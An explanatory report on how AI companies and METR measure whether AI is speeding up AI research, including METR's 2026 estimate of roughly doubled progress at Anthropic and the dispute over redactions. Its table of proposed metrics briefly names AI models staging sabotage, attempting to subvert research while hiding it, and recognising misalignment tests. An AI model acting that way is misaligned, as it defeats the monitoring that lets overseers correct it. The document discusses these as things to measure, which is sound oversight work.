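Other benchmarks have saturated just as fast. Anthropic describes one in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for that winter already described the new suite as nearly saturated. Strange Attractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that METR had designed these tasks to avoid saturation.

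Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of four research skills: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. They know of benchmarks for only the first two. Since full automation requires all four, these benchmarks may give little warning until shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next. A realistic test of strategy would need a large codebase and records of past experiments, but companies keep theirs secret, and public ones may already be in the models' training data.

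These tests also miss gains from AI that assists people, because they measure AI working alone, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none of them thought it could.

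That count of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and the count would still have been zero. Five of them gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate count is 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer.

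METR also objected to the survey's wording. The introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of automated research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz also agreed with releasing the model, but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's was worse.

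METR also points out that ruling out full automation isn't enough, since progress could accelerate dramatically while people still chose the direction.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, about how AI affects the speed and value of their work. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful work a person produces. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours instead of two days gains a lot of speed, but may gain very little value if she would not have built it without AI.

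The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which of three questions METR used. On one of those questions, respondents recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

Even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their own gains in the past. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

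Surveys are cheap and fast, so a company could run one every month and track the trend. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers. It also wants to survey the same people again to see whether their forecasts came true.

### Controlled trials

A randomised trial doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. In METR's first trial, which used early-2025 tools, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is the main reason to distrust surveys.

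In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

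Leaving tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, AI saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. There is a hint of this in METR's data. A blogger, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

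METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task took.

As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the speed-up grows. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with set tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. All of these take time, and the second trial took six months to produce a result that its designers don't trust.

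Records of people's sessions with coding agents are quicker to collect. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven of METR's technical staff on the tasks they gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real productivity gain, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean people create ten times as much value.

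### Counting the work that AI does

AI companies can also measure how much of their own work their models already do. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect, and it passed 80% at Anthropic in May. That share has little room left to rise, and writing code is only one part of research.

The amount of code is more informative, but people disagree about how to interpret it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with him.

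If code is a third of what goes into research, and the elasticity of substitution between code and everything else is 1, eight times as much code doubles research output. But if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises only 1.6-fold.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to cover research as a whole. The company rates its research work by how large a part Claude played in it. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A change in how generously they judge could move the figure even if the work stayed the same. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely change the pace if that quarter mattered least to it, while good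 assistance on the other three quarters could speed research up considerably.

OpenAI's measures, from the same month, track how long a person would have needed for each research task its staff gave to AI, and whether the AI succeeded with or without help. Based on its own measurements, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

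How often people have to intervene in AI's work could be an early sign, because it should fall before AI can run long projects alone. But OpenAI counts successful tasks and Anthropic rates Claude's part in the work, so nobody can use their figures to tell which company has automated more.

### The slope of a capability index

A capability index takes the longest of these measures to show a change. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points a year and the rate suddenly doubles. Three months later, a new model would score 3.5 points above the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from an error of two points either way. The difference would be convincing after six months, when it reached 7 points, but by then the developer would have made a full year of progress at the old rate.

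A slope can also steepen for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up by about 90% in 2024, when AI still gave researchers little help, so treating the slope alone as a sign of automated research would have led to a false alarm. The slope could also steepen if a company bought many more chips, hired many more researchers or made one important discovery.

To separate out the effect of added computation, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computation a company needs each year to reach the same score. If the score rises faster but this efficiency improves at its old rate, extra chips are the likelier explanation. The method is imperfect because some designs work better at larger scale, so a company that only adds chips can appear to have found better methods. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as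 efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

Hiring records can help test the second explanation. A speedup from a single discovery is harder to recognise at the time, because it looks like a lasting acceleration until progress returns to its old rate. Distinguishing these causes matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires that a doubled rate of progress be plausibly due in large part to automation.

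### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues published 14 proposed metrics in March 2026, six months before the paper on an intelligence explosion. Some of the metrics track whether people can still oversee the research. The table shows how feasible they consider each one.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Saturates, omits messy work | High |
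| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Costly, depends on who takes part | Moderate |
| 3. Staged sabotage by AI | How often company monitoring catches it | Doesn't reveal whether AI would try it unprompted | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How much oversight AI needs | Models may recognise a test | High |
| 5. Efficiency of computation | How fast methods improve | Can't identify the cause | Moderate to high |
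| 6. Staff surveys | Where AI helps most | Subjective | High |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Influence over training and release | Staff may understate it | Low to moderate |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing work to directing AI | Time isn't output | Moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Errors that escape review | Reviewers miss some defects | Low to moderate |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | AI may hide its attempts | Low to moderate |
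| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Replacement of staff, fewer overseers | Hiring changes for other reasons | Moderate to high |
| 12. Uses of computation | Growth in AI working inside the company | Demand from customers also changes it | Moderate to high |
| 13. Computation's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Bigger training runs also raise it | High |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | How far the company trusts AI | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

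The metrics are more useful together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, a company has more reason to worry than if only one of these happened. Comparing safety teams with other teams would also indicate whether safety research is speeding up as much as other research.

### Which measures could give warning

Like Toner and colleagues, Chan and colleagues count tests of research ability as leading indicators. They class many of their other metrics as lagging, but some of these could still give warning before a threshold based on the rate of progress is crossed. A company hands work to AI first, its research then speeds up, and the better models that result take months to train and test. The size of the tasks that staff delegate, the computation that AI agents use inside the company, and the list of actions the agents may take on their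 own could therefore all change before the measured rate of progress does.

The number of researchers a company employs is likely to be a late sign that AI is speeding up its research. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable while some steps still require people, so a company might hire more researchers shortly before it needs fewer.

Measures of automation can also change very little just before a large acceleration. By Amdahl's law, a company that fully automates 50% of its research can go at most twice as fast, and at 60% the limit is 2.5 times. Going from 90% to 95%, an increase half as large, raises the limit from 10 times to 20. The share of research that people still do is therefore more useful to watch, though the last few percent may be the hardest to measure.

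More data might not end the disagreement about where AI research is heading. Participants in the Georgetown workshop who expected slow progress could treat a weakness, such as AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard, as evidence of a lasting bottleneck, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the weakness would soon disappear. Toner and colleagues still want companies to collect the indicators. They rate three as both especially valuable and easy to gather now: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of improvement in training methods, and the impressions of the companies' researchers.

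### Who gets to see the evidence

AI companies hold most of the information that would show whether AI is speeding up their research, and they publish what they choose. Toner and colleagues point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice do little to get companies to disclose indicators of automated research. One option they give is a two-tier system, in which companies send detailed reports to the government and publish more general ones. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could require reports under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Better protection for whistleblowers would help if a company hid something alarming but legal.

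Some workshop participants with government experience warned that requiring companies by law to share information could backfire. Companies already share a good deal informally, and a requirement might lead their lawyers to restrict what staff can tell officials. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially and governments combine the reports into industry-wide figures. This would protect commercial secrets but make it harder to notice one company pulling ahead.

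Outside checks would also matter, because a company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate how much it has automated. METR provided such a check when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey and corrected the count of zero out of 16. Anthropic made no redactions, but the terms of that pilot allowed it to veto publication.

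## What METR found inside Anthropic in 2026

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its conclusions, published on 5 November, METR judged that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

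### What METR could see

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and graded answers. It also provided records of the computation it used for training, the efficiency of its methods, its staff numbers, the code its staff produced and its spending on running AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 employees and read the company's internal surveys. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

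Anthropic could turn down METR's requests, and did so in a few cases where it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores for those models therefore come from Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

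### How METR arrived at 1.9x

The main public evidence is a graph of Claude models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by the day when most employees gained access, which puts them on the same timeline as the public ones. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph with a Claude model's help and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which would make the earlier rate about 15 points a year.

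Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers the error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how difficult the index assumes its tasks to be, because solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a bigger gain if they are far apart in difficulty than if they are close together. When METR varied assumptions like this one, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still came out near 2x. However, the scores alone can't rule out 1.1x, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

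### Why the unreleased models matter

The pace of improvement in Anthropic's public models changed less. Their yearly gain on Epoch's index rose from about 14 points to about 17 after November 2025, only 1.2 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz observed that a single jump at Mythos could explain these scores.

Results from later models can show whether that is right. A one-time jump would put every later model the same distance above the old trend line, while a steeper slope would make that distance grow. If the slope rose from 15 to 29 points a year, the distance would grow by 14 points a year, so a model that reached staff in October would be about 9 points further above the old line than Mythos Preview, which reached them in February. The three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished between July and October, extend the graph far enough to show this difference. According to Brinsa, they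 made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

They may add less independent evidence than three models normally would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and suspects each came from the same pretraining run as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by less than two points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If this is right, the case against a single jump depends heavily on Model 4.

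The unreleased models also help explain why Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up kept changing. Mowshowitz notes that the company estimated at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and then about 1.7x in the system card for a small Haiku model. Including the newest internal models raised the figure from 1.7x to METR's 1.9x.

These differences are small compared with the error in the scores. If the old rate was 15 points a year, 1.7x means about 26 points a year and 1.9x means about 29. After a year the two trends are three points apart, and a single model's score can be off by about two points, so one or two new models at the end of the graph can move the estimate from one figure to the other. The rise from 1.5x to 1.9x took about six weeks, and it is weak evidence about whether research sped up during those weeks. The 1.5x was also a minimum, so a higher estimate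 doesn't contradict it.

Anthropic's private estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were higher than its public ones. In August, it said in the public version of a risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR reviewed both the public and private versions, and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

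### How METR reached its overall judgement

METR's figure of about 2x is a judgement based on all the evidence it saw, including the parts that Anthropic redacted. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the people on the project agreed on 2x.

METR considered a large acceleration surprising on general grounds. Because AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computation, a company's overall pace should rise sharply only if some other input grows a great deal. METR then had to work out which input had grown.

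METR had Anthropic's records and confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but that growth was already part of the old trend, so only faster growth could have made the trend steeper. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in 80,000 Hours' account these can't explain why it has lasted.

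That left AI as the most likely main cause. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The interviews support part of this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

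80,000 Hours also points to the timing, since the trend changed at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This is weak evidence that Claude caused the change, because a model that reached staff in October 2025 came from research done in the months before, when Claude was less capable. METR also believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The later evidence is better, since Claude's share of the research grew during 2026 and staff described early signs of it working autonomously in several parts of model training.

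METR gave little weight to the best-known figure from its visit, the average of about 12x that staff reported for their own productivity. The figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and it is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the voters meant by it. Staff had reported about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of 4x, taken literally, would mean AI is as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they now work, including time for meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely, and a literal 12x is even harder to believe. The staff may have meant only the tasks they give to Claude, which would fit a much smaller overall gain. In one of Kwa's scenarios, programming has become at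 least 23 times faster and researchers spend their time on other bottlenecks.

### Whether anything will slow it down

METR looked for limits on progress in four areas: new ideas for algorithms, computation for training, computation for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of them would stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR is not confident in this view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to Mowshowitz, and outsiders can't tell how close any of the limits is.

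A company can avoid every limit that would stop progress and still not accelerate further. Its models might keep improving at 2x for years if better models don't speed up research enough. METR concludes only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

The boldest predictions assume that the acceleration will compound. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the project or see the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasons that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cunningham and colleagues, using older data, estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

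### Other readings of the same data

METR lists several reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. AECI consists mostly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, such as a programming problem with a right answer. AI may be improving faster at these than at messier work, partly because developers can train on them directly. The index could also have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that progress may have been unusually slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

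METR might also be understating it, because some growth rates may have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes changed less than the models' real-world effects. For example, math scores haven't started rising much faster, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from every developer. Part of Anthropic's speed-up may have come from catching up with its rivals. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and make the comparison understate Anthropic's progress.

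Toby Ord instead bases his figure of 1.4x on the one-time gain he attributes to the size of the Mythos training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility of such a gain when Mythos Preview appeared, and predicted that Anthropic's pace might fall back once its use of computation returned to trend. The post also suggested that Anthropic may optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own scores.

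The unreleased models count against a pure jump, as dprkay concedes, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord differently. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. This may well be true, and 80,000 Hours adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously, but Ord has no way to check Shlegeris's answer.

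In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the cause of the speedup METR found, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the 2024 change, since they weren't good enough yet. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, one might expect the leading edge of the industry to have sped up twice. Instead each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

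This would explain why the industry's best public score has stayed on the same trend line since September 2024, and why METR's estimate shrinks when it includes other developers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the trend changed, so the theory also has to explain the delay. Anthropic may have taken that long to scale up this kind of training.

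If Anthropic was only late to reasoning training, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up the research and keeps getting better at it, the line should bend upwards. METR's hint that some growth rates have risen again fits the second explanation better, though a few more months of scores would be much stronger evidence.

The table collects the estimates.

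| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5x | Anthropic | System card for Opus 5.5 |
| About 1.7x | Anthropic | System card for a Haiku model, before the newest internal models |
| 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | METR | Anthropic's public and internal models, before and after October 2025 |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | METR | The same scores under other assumptions |
| 1.4x | METR | Models from all developers |
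| 1.4x | Ord, as 80,000 Hours reports | One-time jump at Mythos |
| 1.63x | dprkay | Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope |
| About 2x (1.3x to 3x) | METR | Overall judgement, including redacted evidence |

On all of these readings, Anthropic is speeding up. Some people who doubted it have changed their minds. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to weaken it, and was convinced. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong. The readings differ more on the cause and on whether the acceleration will continue.

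The study covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may have sped up more or less than Anthropic, and METR's visit gives no information about what their unreleased models can do. METR's next publication, on 20 November, covered public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

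### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic also could not stop METR from publishing its highest-level conclusions about risk. The published version contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

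Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He believes Anthropic made the right choice, though it is still weighing the pros and cons, and he promises that the company will publish its own analysis of its pace.

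The roadmap argument is strong for some kinds of evidence. If one training method gained far more from AI than the others, every rival would want to know which one. The argument is less convincing for METR's detailed description of the data it had seen, which Anthropic also redacted. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover, so readers can't judge how many redactions the argument applies to.

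METR records Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This matters more because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Someone else with the same documents might have settled on 1.5x, or attributed a smaller share to AI.

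Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the United States Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to ask for the full report. Officials or other researchers could then examine the evidence and give a second opinion. Keeping the evidence confidential, rather than publishing it, would largely address McCandlish's concern about rivals.

### What it means for the interval between generations

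METR measured how fast scores rise, which gives the time between model generations only if each generation improves on the last by a fixed amount. If that amount is 4 points on AECI, a new generation takes about 14 weeks at the old rate of 15 points a year and about seven weeks at twice that rate. Four points matches Anthropic's average gain per release on Epoch's index before late 2025, if the two scales are similar.

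METR's range of 1.3x to 3x therefore gives intervals between generations of about ten and a half weeks down to four and a half. At 1.3x, a ten-week test would finish just before the next generation arrived, but at 3x, two more generations would arrive while it was running. Whether testing of that length can keep up therefore depends on where in METR's range the true speedup falls.

Anthropic finished three of the unreleased models within about four months, but these dates don't establish that its research sped up. The training runs may have overlapped, and their end dates don't show how long each model took to make. If dprkay is right about shared pretraining, some of the models are variants of public models, not new generations. METR lists only one other unreleased model, from 2022, so there is no earlier series of internal models to compare them with.

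The dates do show how far behind outside testers can be. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and released a variant of it, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Testers who began on the day of release started at least five weeks, and possibly three months, after training ended. METR's assessment doesn't include how long Anthropic's own safety tests took on any of the three models, or whether staff were already using a model for research during those tests.

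## How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its conclusions, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI research threshold in its own framework. In February and again in August, it had concluded that it had not met the threshold. The documents from those nine months are a rare public record of a company trying to notice when it crosses an early threshold.

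| Published in 2026 | Document | What it covers | Conclusion | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Not met | Mythos Preview, in staff use that month |
| 8 May | METR's review of that report | The same models | Risk very low, but the argument is inadequate | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
| 14 August | Anthropic's next risk report | Models up to 15 July, including Model 2 | Not met | Possibly Model 3 |
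| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The same models | Risk low, but threshold plausibly met | Models 3 and 4 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, with some uncertainty | Model 4 |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Expected future models and overall pace | Met | – |

### February: could Claude replace a researcher?

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the model couldn't automate those either. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated,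 so the argument depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines this reasoning step by step. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low, since progress could speed up dramatically while people still chose the direction. METR also thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly, for example by comparing AI with human experts in several fields.

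METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. One of its reasons was that there had been no reports of automated research after months of public use. That reason cannot apply to a model that stays inside the company.

The review took nine weeks. METR received Anthropic's non-public material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Its conclusion explicitly excluded Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic's staff had been using for more than two months when the review was published.

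METR's main criticism turned out to matter. Anthropic declared its threshold met because of the pace of progress, even though it still had no model that seemed close to replacing its researchers.

### August: just under double

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August, ran to 186 pages and covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic revealed in its report that it already had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

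Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in the rating, since the company's best task-based tests had saturated. The argument now covered pace as well as replacement, which partly met METR's objection. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Zinner quotes the company's estimate from its leading indicators, an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but believed that its models had since become "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

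METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report. That is "less than a factor of 2", but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. The difference is also too small to measure. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, 1.97 times and 2 times that rate differ by less than half a point a year. A single model's score can be off by about two points, so the gap would take more than four years to grow as large as that error.

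METR therefore concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR's terms had improved since the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. But the review still appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4 by then.

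### October and November: the share prospectus

The next statements came in documents written for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that a company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in the United States. Zinner compared the form's passage on the AI research threshold with the versions in two later amendments.

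In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. In the same amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can develop, test and put in place suitable safety measures. Anthropic wrote the threshold because of this concern, which the filing lists as a risk to shareholders.

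On 5 November, the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on Anthropic's pace and its position against its own policy, according to his statement in ETV Bharat. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had judged the threshold met. It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, but kept the admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

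Anthropic had said in the system card that it would soon publish more on overall trends in acceleration, but that report did not appear before the declaration. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the August risk report was still the latest dated entry. Anthropic said in the prospectus that further reports would follow.

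The share sale may have affected when the public learned of the decision. The 10 November amendment also set the price range at $70 to $78 a share, which valued Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that companies revise these filings for reasons that include regulators' comments, new business developments and management's choices about disclosure. The amendment dates therefore show when Anthropic disclosed its view, but only roughly when it formed it. If the wording of 2 November was accurate, the company decided in the next eight days. METR's report came out during those days, but it used data that Anthropic already had.

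Investors can sue a company for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers tend to include anything that might matter. The warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold could be ordinary legal caution. Declaring the threshold met is a bigger step, because Anthropic's own policy attaches plans and precautions to meeting it.

### How late the declaration was

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. At twice the old rate, the progress made in that time would previously have taken nearly eight months. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training at least two models in that period, Models 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, probably before the crossing, since the August report covers it. The company also made three main public releases during the period: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

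The 17 weeks are not a firm upper limit, because Anthropic could have crossed the threshold before 15 July. METR assessed the models that existed on 15 July because the August report covered nothing after that date. Anthropic could also have crossed the threshold later, or not at all before November, depending on what one compares the current pace with.

The threshold in Anthropic's July policy is double the rate that the company would expect without significant help from AI. That rate can be read as the trend before the speed-up began. METR's overall estimate for October is about twice that trend, so on this reading Anthropic had reached the threshold, within the estimate's margin of error. Ajeya Cotra read it this way and wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

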